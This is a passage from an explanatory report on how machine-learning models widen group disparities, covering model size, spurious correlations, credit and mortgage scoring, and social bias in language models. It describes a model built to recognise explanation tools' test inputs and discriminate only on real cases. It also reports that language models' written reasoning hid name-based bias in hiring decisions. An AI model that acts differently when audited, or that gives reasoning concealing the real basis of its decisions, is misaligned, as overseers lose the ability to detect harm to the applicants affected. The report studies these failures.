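Equal group sizes are therefore not always enough. Bell and Sagun narrowed the accuracy gaps for faces labelled as black by adding more of them, until that group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. Showing the model those faces twice as often while keeping the groups equal also helped, but less.

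Sharing a model can also help the group that is harder to learn. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten digits coloured red or green at random, after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did worse because of the wrong labels. A shared model did almost equally well on both colours, because a green 7 has the same shape as a red 7 and the model could learn that shape from the more accurately labelled red examples. Their paper, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, also derives formulas for the gap between groups in a simplified model and confirms that the gap can widen even when the groups are equal in size. Sharing is more likely to help when the same rule works for both groups, and more likely to harm when they need different rules, like the hospital's two groups of patients with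 different recovery times.

### Which errors widen the gap

A single figure for amplification doesn't show which mistakes caused it. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks it down in a study of software that marks short written answers to science questions. The study compares students who are still learning English with everyone else, and measures amplification by how much the gap between the groups' rates of top marks grows. With two groups and one outcome, this is exactly twice Wang and Russakovsky's figure, so the hiring example scores 0.6 instead of 0.3.

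A false positive here is an answer that gets a top mark from the software but not from the human marker, and a false negative is the reverse. Counting each as a share of all the answers from a group,

increase in the gap = (FP in the favoured group − FP in the other group) + (FN in the other group − FN in the favoured group)

where FP stands for false positives and FN for false negatives. The same formula works for the hiring example, treating the managers' decisions as correct:

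| Group | Rejected by managers, hired by the cut-off (FP) | Hired by managers, rejected by the cut-off (FN) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 36% | 6% |
| Q | 6% | 36% |

The increase is (36 − 6) + (36 − 6) = 60 points, which takes the gap from 20 to 80. By the managers' standard, half of the increase comes from undeserved acceptances in P and half from undeserved rejections in Q. A company that looked only for wrongly rejected members of Q would miss the half that comes from P.

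The marking study used answers that 13- and 14-year-olds in California wrote to five science questions. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got top marks. The researchers deliberately trained the software on a small sample, which contained very few top-scoring answers from English learners. On all five questions, the software widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or about 3% to 9% of the gap in the human marks.

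Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that the software learned what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent writers, so it scored correct answers in less standard English too low. The formula is consistent with that explanation, but they report only the total increase, not how much each kind of error contributed. Their attempt to fix the problem gives the explanation mixed support. Adding 20 more real top-scoring answers from English learners clearly reduced average amplification on three questions, but hardly changed it on a fourth and slightly increased it on the fifth. They also tried adding artificial answers, made by having a language model rewrite other students' good answers in the style of English learners, and this reduced amplification on four of the five questions. Results varied a lot between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

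### What zero amplification leaves in place

A model that hired 60% of P and 40% of Q would have an amplification of zero, because it would repeat the managers' disparity exactly. A score of zero therefore means that the model has not increased the disparity. A fair result in this example, with a 50% chance for both groups, would score −0.1.

The COMPAS scores show the same limit in real data. Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off, as expected from scores designed to be calibrated for each race. Yet at every realistic cut-off, there was a large racial disparity in how often people who did not reoffend had been rated high risk, the disparity ProPublica had reported. This doesn't contradict the amplification Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found, because they compared a new model's predictions with the COMPAS ratings, not the ratings with later outcomes.

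Measured amplification also depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns a fill-in-the-blank language model associated with various occupations. For the same set of answers, amplification was 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 compared with the actual shares of men and women in those jobs in the United States. The measure can't determine which baseline is right, so someone has to decide whether the model should match today's workforce or treat the sexes equally.

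Faulty labels can also widen disparities. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examines software that outlines tumours and performs worse for younger patients. The gap between age groups looked 40% larger when measured against lower-quality labels than against the best available ones. Training on the lower-quality labels widened the gap, even though the age groups were balanced.

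Separating the disparity a model inherits from the disparity it adds can still help when the two call for different responses. American law sometimes lets an employer use a criterion that disadvantages one group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that this leaves open whether the justification covers only the inherited difference or the added one as well, and they propose that regulators state explicitly which. A court might accept that qualified applicants are more common in one group, and that scores should reflect this, without allowing a cut-off to turn a 2-point difference into a 100-point one.

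## Whether larger and more flexible models widen disparities

In the cases so far, more complex models haven't consistently widened disparities, so developers can't count on reducing a disparity by choosing a simpler model. Logistic regression, a rigid formula, widened the racial gap in the COMPAS ratings, while the accuracy gap in Blattner and Nelson's flexible credit models was no wider than in a simple one. Researchers have also run experiments that change a model's size or flexibility and keep the data the same. Complexity widens disparities in some of these experiments and narrows them in others, and the details of the experiments explain much of the difference.

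### Small networks can amplify too

Hall and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled test of model size. They needed groups that a network could easily tell apart but that had nothing to do with what the pictures showed, so they took CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, and inverted some of them, as in a photographic negative. Inverted pictures formed one group and ordinary pictures the other. The researchers then randomly split the collection's classes into a positive half and a negative half, and trained networks to predict which half a picture's class belonged to.

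In one experiment, researchers created a disparity by inverting 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. As a result, 80% of the uninverted pictures were positive, compared with 20% of the inverted ones. A network would amplify this disparity if the share of pictures it predicted to be positive differed between the two groups by more than 60 percentage points.

The networks had between 8 and 110 layers. In a separate test, Hall and colleagues varied the width, the number of calculations each layer does in parallel. In both tests, amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell as the networks grew, and rose again in the largest. The smallest could amplify more than the largest.

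Hall and colleagues suggest a different reason for each side of the V. A very small network can't recognise the objects well, so it relies on inversion, which is easy to detect. A very large network can recognise both the object and the inversion, and using both makes its predictions more confident, which lowers the loss. They did not test these explanations directly. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified bias least.

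Amplification also changed a great deal as a single network trained. It was strongest early on, when a 110-layer network had learned to classify the pictures that fitted the pattern, such as ordinary positive ones, but got most of the exceptions wrong. It declined as the network learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end.

Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the objects determined the picture's group. The outcome was now easier to recognise than the group, and the network's early predictions showed a smaller disparity than the labels. They also blended pairs of pictures, with the first picture determining the label and the second the group. The network dampened the disparity when the first picture was more visible. As the second became more prominent, the network began to amplify the disparity,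 and the amplification grew. These networks all had 110 layers, so networks of the same size can either amplify or dampen a disparity.

Beyond a certain point, training on more pictures also reduced amplification. But networks trained on very few pictures amplified less too, probably because they had learned accidental details of those pictures and missed the real pattern, including the disparity.

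These results come from yes-or-no tasks with two artificial groups. A network could detect inversion in 96% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, and few real group traits are as easy to see in every image. The experiments are good evidence that size has no fixed effect, but they don't show where the bottom of the V lies for a hiring or medical model.

### Large networks and rare exceptions

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but fails for some groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women. A network trained to identify blond hair can therefore do well by relying partly on a person's sex, but it will then misclassify many blond men.

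In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on this task. They divided the pictures into four groups (blond women, blond men, and women and men with other hair colours) and recorded the worst-group error, which is the highest of the four groups' error rates. Because blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures, the researchers reweighted the data by dividing each picture's loss by its group's share of the collection, so that all four groups counted equally.

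The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new pictures. As the networks got wider, they became overparameterized, meaning they had more parameters than they needed to fit every training example. They made no mistakes on the training pictures, and their average error on new ones fell. But their worst-group error rose to more than 60%, and the worst group was blond men.

Larger models also had a higher worst-group error on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A model with 90 adjustable features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while the lowest among models large enough to fit all the training pictures was 42.4%.

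These results are the best-known evidence that large models harm minorities, but they apply to a particular training method. Sagawa and colleagues also found two ways to reverse them.

### Why fitting everything can favour the wrong rule

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 training examples. Each example has a core feature, which is related to the label in every group, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The core feature is noisy, so a rule based on it alone gets about 16% of examples wrong, while a rule based on the spurious feature, which has almost no noise, gets only the 10% where feature and label disagree wrong.

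An overparameterized model ends up fitting all 3,000 examples whichever rule it uses. It does this by memorising the ones the rule gets wrong, using accidental details that won't help with new cases. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. A rough count shows why the mix of groups is so important:

| Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label | Left to memorise with the spurious rule | Left to memorise with the core rule |
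|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | About 480 |
| 50% | 1,500 | About 480 |

In the first row, the spurious rule requires less memorising than the core rule. Large models trained on this dataset relied on the spurious feature, and their worst-group error was around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. In the second row, the groups are balanced and the core rule requires less memorising. Here, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model.

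The effect also disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, or made it noisy enough to be less informative than the core feature. So large models did worse than small ones for the minority only when exceptions were rare and the spurious feature was more informative than the core one. Hall and colleagues found a similar condition for amplification, although the two studies measured different things.

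Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of the argument for a simplified linear model, in which extra noise features provide the capacity to memorise. Many such models fit the training data perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Memorising an example adds a roughly fixed amount to that sum. For some constants a, b and c,

sum with the spurious rule ≤ a + b × (number of exceptions)

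sum with the core rule ≥ c × (number of all examples)

If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious rule has the smaller sum, so training produces it. The proof covers only extreme cases, where at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the spurious pattern. In those cases, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small reweighted one can get less than a quarter wrong. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that real models may rely on a spurious feature for other reasons, such as when the right rule is reliable but complicated.

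### Reweighting, discarding data and doing neither

The same artificial dataset shows why reweighting helps small models. A model too small to memorise the exceptions will make some training errors. After reweighting, the exceptions carry half of the total weight, so the spurious rule has a weighted error of 50% while the core rule's is still only 16%, and training favours the core rule. A large model can reduce the loss on every example almost to zero, so multiplying that loss by a large weight changes very little. In the simplified linear model, training produces exactly the same parameters with or without the weights.

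Without reweighting, small models do badly too, because the spurious rule misclassifies only 10% of the examples and so beats the core rule. Worst-group error was above 48% at every model size on the artificial data, above 50% at every size on CelebA, and about 44% on Waterbirds. Trained this way, a small model misclassifies the exceptions to the spurious rule, while a large one memorises those in the training data and misclassifies new ones. Model size therefore made little difference to the worst group unless the developer had already done something to help that group.

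Discarding data worked much better. Sagawa and colleagues randomly removed pictures from the three larger CelebA groups until each was as small as the group of blond men, which left 3.4% of the collection. They then trained networks on the remaining pictures without weights.

| Training data for CelebA | Network | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | Widest | 4.6% | Over 50% |
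| All pictures, reweighted | Narrowest | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| All pictures, reweighted | Overparameterized | Below 11.3% | Over 60% |
| 3.4% of pictures, equal groups | Overparameterized | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Discarding more than 96% of the data gave the best result for the worst group because sex no longer helped predict hair colour. Half of the blond people in the smaller collection were men, so a rule based on sex would have been wrong for half of the pictures, and the network would have had to memorise them. With equal groups, making the network larger lowered both the average and the worst-group error. However, networks trained on the smaller collection had more than twice the average error of the widest network trained on all the data. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the latter, which misclassified most blond men.

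Discarding data and reweighting both require information about groups. The developer has to know which training pictures show men and has to suspect that the network will wrongly rely on sex to make its predictions.

### Ordinary training without group information

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examines the more common situation, in which the developer doesn't know the groups and trains on all the data, giving every example equal weight. It tests several families of image networks and the language model BERT, varying both depth and width. The tests use Waterbirds, two tasks from CelebA, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading sign that the second sentence contradicts the first.

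In these experiments, larger models generally did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones. Networks that started from random parameters performed about the same on that group regardless of size. Pretrained networks, which had first been trained on another large dataset, improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained network with 152 layers was about 18% lower than that of one with 18 layers. On the CelebA tasks, size made no significant difference even with pretraining.

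Pham and colleagues advise developers who lack group information to use larger pretrained models. Their results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size did little harm without reweighting. But worst-group errors in some of these experiments were close to 50%, which is no better than guessing in a yes-or-no task, so there was limited room for them to get worse. When group information was available, using it in training to reduce the worst group's loss generally worked better than ordinary training.

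It is less certain why pretraining helps. A network that has already learned to recognise birds may tell species apart more reliably, and so rely less on the background. Pham and colleagues left this question to later work.

### Penalties, stopping early and a theory of size

The number of parameters isn't the only limit on what a model can fit. Developers often add a penalty to the loss that keeps the parameters small, a technique called regularisation:

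quantity that training minimises = average loss + λ × (sum of squared parameters)

A stronger penalty (a higher λ) makes individual examples harder to fit, so a model with millions of parameters may behave like a less flexible one. When Sagawa and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to stop large reweighted models from fitting every training example, worst-group error fell substantially. The larger models then did better than the smaller ones on Waterbirds, but a small network was still best on CelebA. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high however strong the penalty was.

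Hall and colleagues found another V-shaped curve when they varied the penalty. Networks with a very weak penalty amplified the disparity, and so did those with a very strong one, presumably because they could learn little except the easiest clue. A blanket rule to penalise complexity would therefore have worsened amplification in some of their networks.

Subramonian and colleagues tried to explain such results with a theory of ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features with the penalty shown above. To represent model size, they passed the features through a random mixing step, whose number of outputs is the number of parameters the model can adjust. They then derived formulas for each group's error when the dataset is very large, and calculated Bell and Sagun's amplification factor, which is above 1 when sharing a model widens the gap.

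The theory's predictions depend on how many parameters there are for each training example. The table shows the general pattern for two groups of equal size, with three features for every four examples:

| Parameters per training example | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one | About 1 | Below 1 (narrower gap) |
| Close to one | About 1 | Below 1 at first, then above 1 as the penalty weakens further |
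| More than one | About 1 | Above 1 (wider gap) |

Stopping training early acts much like a strong penalty, because the parameters start small and have little time to grow. In this theory, training for a time t is roughly equivalent to setting λ to 1/t. Long training therefore narrows the gap in small models and widens it in large ones. For models with about one parameter per example, an intermediate penalty or training time may be best.

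The theory also predicts that very large models will widen the gap if there are more features than training examples, and that the effect is strongest when the two numbers are similar. Some differences in error are predicted to remain however large the model becomes, particularly if many features vary only within the minority group and are irrelevant to the label. The labels here have no systematic error, so this effect of extra features is separate from the harm they can do when the label is biased.

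Some of these predictions seem to conflict with the experiments of Hall and colleagues, whose networks amplified bias most at the start of training and when they were very small. The theory predicts almost no amplification after short training. The results probably differ because the theory's groups have the same average label, so group membership alone does not help predict the label. Hall and colleagues deliberately linked the group to the label, so even small and partly trained networks could easily use one to predict the other. They also measured how often each group got a positive prediction, while the theory compares errors.

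The theory applies only partly to real networks. It assumes that features follow a normal distribution, and its model lacks the nonlinear functions that let a neural network represent complicated patterns. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that amplification may work differently in networks with these functions. They tested a real network on the red and green digits with different amounts of label error, and the shared model dampened the gap during training, as predicted. Because that experiment tracked training time, it supports the theory's predictions about data and training better than its predictions about model size. Developers can use the formulas to narrow the range of penalties and training times to try, but not to calculate the right penalty.

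### A more flexible formula for mortgage risk

A model can be more flexible without having any new information. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used records of nearly 10 million American mortgages to study what happens when lenders replace logistic regression with a random forest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. It can learn, for example, that a small deposit is risky only for people with high debts, whereas logistic regression can capture such a combination only if someone adds it to the model.

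The random forest predicted default more accurately, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations. The new model might have inferred from combinations of features which borrowers were black or Hispanic, and then scored them as a group. Or it might have fit the real relationship between borrowers' finances and default more closely.

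Greater flexibility can widen a gap even if the model learns nothing about group membership, as an invented example shows. Groups P and Q each have 1,000 borrowers, spread across three income levels, and their default rates depend only on income. A rigid model must fit a straight line through the three levels, while a flexible model can learn the actual rate at each one.

| Income | Borrowers from P | Borrowers from Q | Risk from the straight line | Risk from the flexible model |
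|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 400 | 18.5% | 20% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 11.5% | 10% |
| High | 100 | 400 | 4.5% | 6% |

The straight line gives both groups an average risk of 11.5%. The flexible model gives P an average of 10.6% and Q an average of 12.4%, which are their true default rates. Switching to the flexible model lowers the risk estimate only for borrowers with middle incomes, who are 80% of P but 20% of Q. The gap grows from zero to 1.8 points because incomes in Q are more spread out and the true relationship is curved. If it curved the other way, with middle incomes riskier than a straight line would predict, the flexible model would give Q the lower average risk.

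In the mortgage data, Fuster and colleagues attribute the change in disparities mainly to this kind of flexibility, not to the inference of race or ethnicity. A rule against using proxies for race would therefore not have prevented most of the change.

They also simulated a competitive market in which lenders use the models to decide whom to approve and what interest to charge. With the random forest, the approval gap between groups narrowed slightly, but the gap in interest rates widened. Rates also varied more within each group. More accurate predictions can identify creditworthy people whom lenders would otherwise reject, but they can also lead lenders to charge risky borrowers more. Whether the random forest made lending more unequal therefore depends on whether approvals or interest rates matter more. These results, like others from simulated markets, depend on assumptions about how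 lenders compete.

The mortgage study doesn't contradict Blattner and Nelson, who measured how well a score ranks people within each group. In the example above, the straight line and the flexible model rank everybody in the same order, so their ranking accuracy is identical, but only one produces a gap in average risk.

People may also disagree about whether the wider gap in interest rates is a harm that the model adds. The flexible model in the example estimates both groups' risk correctly. The straight line underestimated Q's risk and overestimated P's, so Q's loans were cheaper than its risk warranted. People who think prices should match risk will see the change as a correction, while people who think the difference in risk comes from past discrimination may prefer the earlier, inaccurate rates.

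### Large pretrained models

The image networks in the experiments from 2020 to 2022 were tiny by current standards. Today's language models have billions of parameters and learn from vast collections of text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Many developers release the same model in several sizes, which allows a rough comparison, though nobody can vary the size of such a model in as controlled a way as Hall and colleagues did.

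In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) compared ten models from three families, ranging from 135 million to 12 billion parameters. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about stereotypes. A typical question mentions a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which of them is the engineer. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text identifies one of them, such as the woman, as the engineer.

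Larger models answered more questions correctly in every family. In the Gemma-3 family, accuracy rose from 39% with 1 billion parameters to 92% with 12 billion. But Paxton and colleagues found no simple relationship between size and bias. Of the older studies they review, one found that size explained little of the variation in fairness, while others found stronger stereotypes in larger models.

A model can give fewer biased answers by answering "unknown" more often. Paxton and colleagues also tested 50 compressed versions of the models, which store each parameter with fewer digits. Biased answers became less common in 26 of them, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, the share of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points and the share of unjustified "unknowns" rose by 16, while overall accuracy hardly changed.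 Counting only the biased answers would have made that compressed model look much fairer.

The wording of the question can also determine the result. Paxton and colleagues tried five wordings, and biased answers changed in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 compressed versions. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined a related choice, whether to ask a model about several groups in one prompt or about each group separately. It calculated the correlation between the number of parameters and the gap between groups for gender, race and religion on five tests. When the prompt compared groups directly, 9 of the 15 correlations were statistically significant, and all 9 linked larger models to wider gaps. When each prompt mentioned only one group, just one was significant.

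This suggests that larger models may have stronger associations that appear when a prompt involves a comparison. A company might see an effect of model size when it asks a language model to choose between two job applicants, but not when it asks the model to assess one applicant at a time. But the models came from different developers, so some of the correlation could reflect differences in their training.

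Comparisons within one model family avoid some of that problem, but they don't show a consistent trend either. *CoBia* (2025) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, using made-up conversations designed to bring out hidden biases. It found no clear relationship between size and bias, and the 32-billion version did best for no obvious reason. *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) tested how well models judge whether a statement or situation is biased, and found that the 14-billion version of Qwen2.5 did worse than three smaller ones.

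The pattern can even differ between model families in the same test. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) measured bias in models that interpret both images and text, using scenarios from education. In the LLaVA family, bias fell steadily as size increased. In the Qwen3-VL family, it rose up to 8 billion parameters but was lower at 32 billion. *Edu-MMBias* suggests that larger models may have the spare capacity to absorb training against bias, but comparing sizes can't separate that explanation from differences in training.

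*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited 194 models that connect pictures with text and related their design to their performance on the group they handled worst. It found that making the models larger was not enough to mitigate bias. This is consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding that, in much smaller networks, increasing size often helped the worst-performing group but left it with a high error rate.

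### When complexity changes a gap

Complexity has no single effect because it changes several things at once. A more complex model can recognise the outcome better, which reduces its need for group membership as a clue. It can also recognise the group better, memorise exceptions, and follow curved relationships that a simpler formula misses. The circumstances determine which of these has the most influence:

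| Circumstances | Likely effect of a larger or more flexible model |
|---|---|
| Group membership predicts the label and is easier to recognise than the outcome | Less amplification as a very small network grows, then more in the largest |
| Exceptions to a spurious correlation are rare, and the developer reweights the groups | Higher worst-group error once the model can memorise the exceptions |
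| The developer trims the same data to equal groups | Lower worst-group error |
| The developer trains on all the data without group information | Little change, or some improvement if the model is pretrained |
| A simple formula misses a real curve in the data | Average scores move apart or together, depending on the curve |
| The records lack the information needed to tell people apart | Little change |

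Developers seldom know in advance which row applies to them, but they can find out by measuring. Hall and colleagues recommend choosing a model's size, penalty and training time by checking amplification on held-back data, as developers already do for accuracy. To do this, developers need to know which group each person in the held-back data belongs to. Choosing a model this way may also reduce its accuracy. In Hall and colleagues' networks, the penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the most accurate predictions.

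## Why flaws are harder to detect in complex models

Choosing a model by measuring its disparities works only if someone measures the right disparity. A developer can often see from a simple model's formula where problems might arise. A complex model's formula is too long to read, so the developer has to rely on tests and summaries, which can miss serious flaws.

### Reading a scorecard

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features:

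points = 50 + 2 × (years in current job) + 10 (for homeowners) − 15 × (missed payments)

The weights are the same for everyone, so the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of each weight times the groups' average difference on that feature. Suppose that, on average, members of Q have spent three fewer years in their jobs than members of P, are 20 percentage points less likely to own a home, and have missed the same number of payments. Their average score is then 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 points lower. Anyone with the formula and the group averages can work out that job tenure accounts for three quarters of the gap, and can ask whether tenure predicts repayment well enough to justify that.

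In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on another. Suppose a career break adds 4 points for people who have always worked full-time but subtracts 16 for people who have worked part-time. If 20% of applicants have worked part-time, whether or not they have had a break, the average effect of a break is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A break still changes the score of everyone who has had one, and people who have also worked part-time, many of them mothers, lose 16 points. An analyst who looked only at the average would think the model ignored career breaks.

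If a model has only two binary features, an analyst could find an interaction between them by printing the score for all four combinations. A model with 500 features has 124,750 pairs that might interact and more than 20 million groups of three.

### Better on average, worse for some

Developers can test a model without reading its formula, but average accuracy can improve while accuracy for a small group falls, as it did for blond men in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

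Comparing error rates by group can reveal a flaw, but only if the developer knows which groups to compare. The people harmed may have nothing in common except an unusual combination of features. Smaller groups also provide too little data for precise estimates. If a bank tests a model on 1,000 customers and 50 of them belong to a small group, an estimated error rate of 20% for that group will have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Dividing those 50 by sex and five age bands leaves about five people in each category.

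Simple models can also do badly for a small group, but the scorecard can't single out a particular combination of features for harsher treatment.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different decisions about many people. Suppose each gets 10% of 1,000 applicants wrong. For yes-or-no decisions,

share of people on whom the models disagree = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × share that both get wrong

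Two models that each make 100 mistakes on the same set of applicants never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but disagree about 200 applicants if none of their mistakes overlap. They may also make different numbers of mistakes within a group. If group Q has 200 applicants, model A might make 20 of its mistakes there and model B might make 60, giving error rates for Q of 10% and 30%. A developer who compares only overall accuracy has no reason to prefer A.

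Complex models are more likely to differ from one training run to the next, even on the same data. An ordinary linear regression with plenty of data has a single best set of weights, so everyone who fits it to the same data gets the same model. Neural networks can end training with different parameters depending on their random starting point, which is why bias amplification varied so much between Wang and Russakovsky's training runs.

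An applicant rejected by model B may therefore get a truthful explanation of B's decision without learning that an equally accurate model would have accepted them. But a developer who trains several models and compares their results across groups may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy.

### Explanations after the fact

Several tools are designed to explain a complex model's predictions after training. LIME, one of the best known, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, also by testing how changing the features affects it.

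The altered copies that LIME and SHAP use often don't resemble real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that recognises the artificial cases and discriminates only in real ones, so that the tools produce a harmless explanation. A clean explanation therefore isn't proof that a model is fair. But because the attack requires deliberate deception, it doesn't show how often explanations of honestly built models mislead. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

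An honest summary can also mislead, as the average effect of zero for career breaks did. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked how much a regulator can achieve with summaries of this kind. In their theoretical model, a lender builds a complex score and the regulator sees only a linear regression of that score on a few variables. The regulator sets the weights in the regression, and the lender controls everything else:

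final score = regulator's weights × summary variables + whatever the lender's preferred model adds beyond them

The choice of variables therefore matters a great deal. In one of their examples, a hiring manager's model scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their CV has gaps. If the company's summary covers only degrees, the manager can still penalise gaps as heavily as they like. If gaps are more common among women, the disparity can then persist.

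Blattner and colleagues then tried this with credit bureau data. The lender's model used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. It was trained on over 500 features of more than 200,000 borrowers. They compared a general summary, which used the variables that best describe the score overall, with a targeted one, which used the variables most closely related to differences between groups.

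| What the regulator requires | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 points |
| A simple regression on a few variables instead of the complex model | 3.5 points |
| A complex model with limits on its general summary | 0.9 points |
| A complex model with limits on its targeted summary | Close to zero |

The complex models predicted risk well even with limits on their summaries, while the simple regression was considerably worse. So a regulator that knows which disparity it cares about can control it without understanding the whole model. But the theory assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does and gets an honest summary, which the lender in Slack and colleagues' scenario would not provide. Equal approval rates also don't mean that the score is equally accurate for both groups.

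### Prejudice against a dialect

A large language model has billions of parameters and no list of features to summarise, so researchers usually test it by changing the input and comparing the answers. An obvious test is to mention a racial group and check the answer for stereotypes. A model can pass this test and still treat people differently when the input only implies their race.

Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found a case of this with African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, they compared how language models described the writers of texts in this dialect and in Standard American English. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models made comparatively positive statements about African Americans when the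 text mentioned race, but negative judgments when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was greatest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found that increasing model size and training with human feedback mostly failed to reduce this hidden prejudice and sometimes made it worse. Haq and Saldías describe a similar result from Bai and colleagues, in which larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had stronger implicit biases than smaller ones, although GPT-4 had little or no bias on standard tests, including BBQ. The models also differed in training, so size may not be the cause. Still, a better BBQ score, which larger models often achieve, doesn't guarantee less implicit bias.

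Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in Standard American English. When the models rated each tweet alone, they gave the standard versions better ratings on nearly every trait, though most of the differences were small to moderate. When the models saw both versions together, the differences mostly grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. The increase was less consistent in further tests on other Llama models.

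Sometimes a model gave both tweets the same or similar ratings, but the probabilities it used to choose those ratings differed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, assigned a higher probability to low intelligence ratings when the tweet was in African American English. Someone who saw only the final ratings could have missed this difference, which could affect a system that uses the probabilities to rank people.

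Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialects in side-by-side comparisons often increased the bias, whereas Hofmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about explicit prompts. One likely reason is that Kondapally's prompts named the dialect, while Hofmann's earlier tests mentioned race. Training can teach a model to be careful about "black people" without affecting how it responds to the name of a dialect.

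Translation weakens these tests because it may slightly change a tweet's meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tried to control for this with 17,479 real tweets in the dialect. It used one language model to translate each tweet into standard English and back, and compared how six other models classified the sentiment of each version. The original and its translation got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. For Gemma-3, the figure was 15% for all pairs and 13% for pairs where the label was the same after the tweet was translated back and native speakers judged the result natural, so translation errors don't explain most of the difference.

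All six models also preferred standard English when choosing how to continue a text, even if the text was in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

A model can also pass a test because the test is too simple. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had language models screen real CVs, changing only the names to suggest a different race or sex. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this simple test, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

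They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2% to 11%. When the details described Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6% to 9%. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

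Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible and deleted them. The gaps stayed about the same, so the researchers could measure the effect but not explain it.

The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked more closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed, and the reasoning still gave only neutral justifications. An employer who checked those justifications one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

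Removing the name from a CV still leaves other clues to the candidate's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests whether such clues bias 18 models by adding social and cultural markers to anonymised CVs. Each model compares the altered CV with a neutral one twice, once in each order, and an unbiased model should prefer each CV equally often. Models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

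### What newer models do

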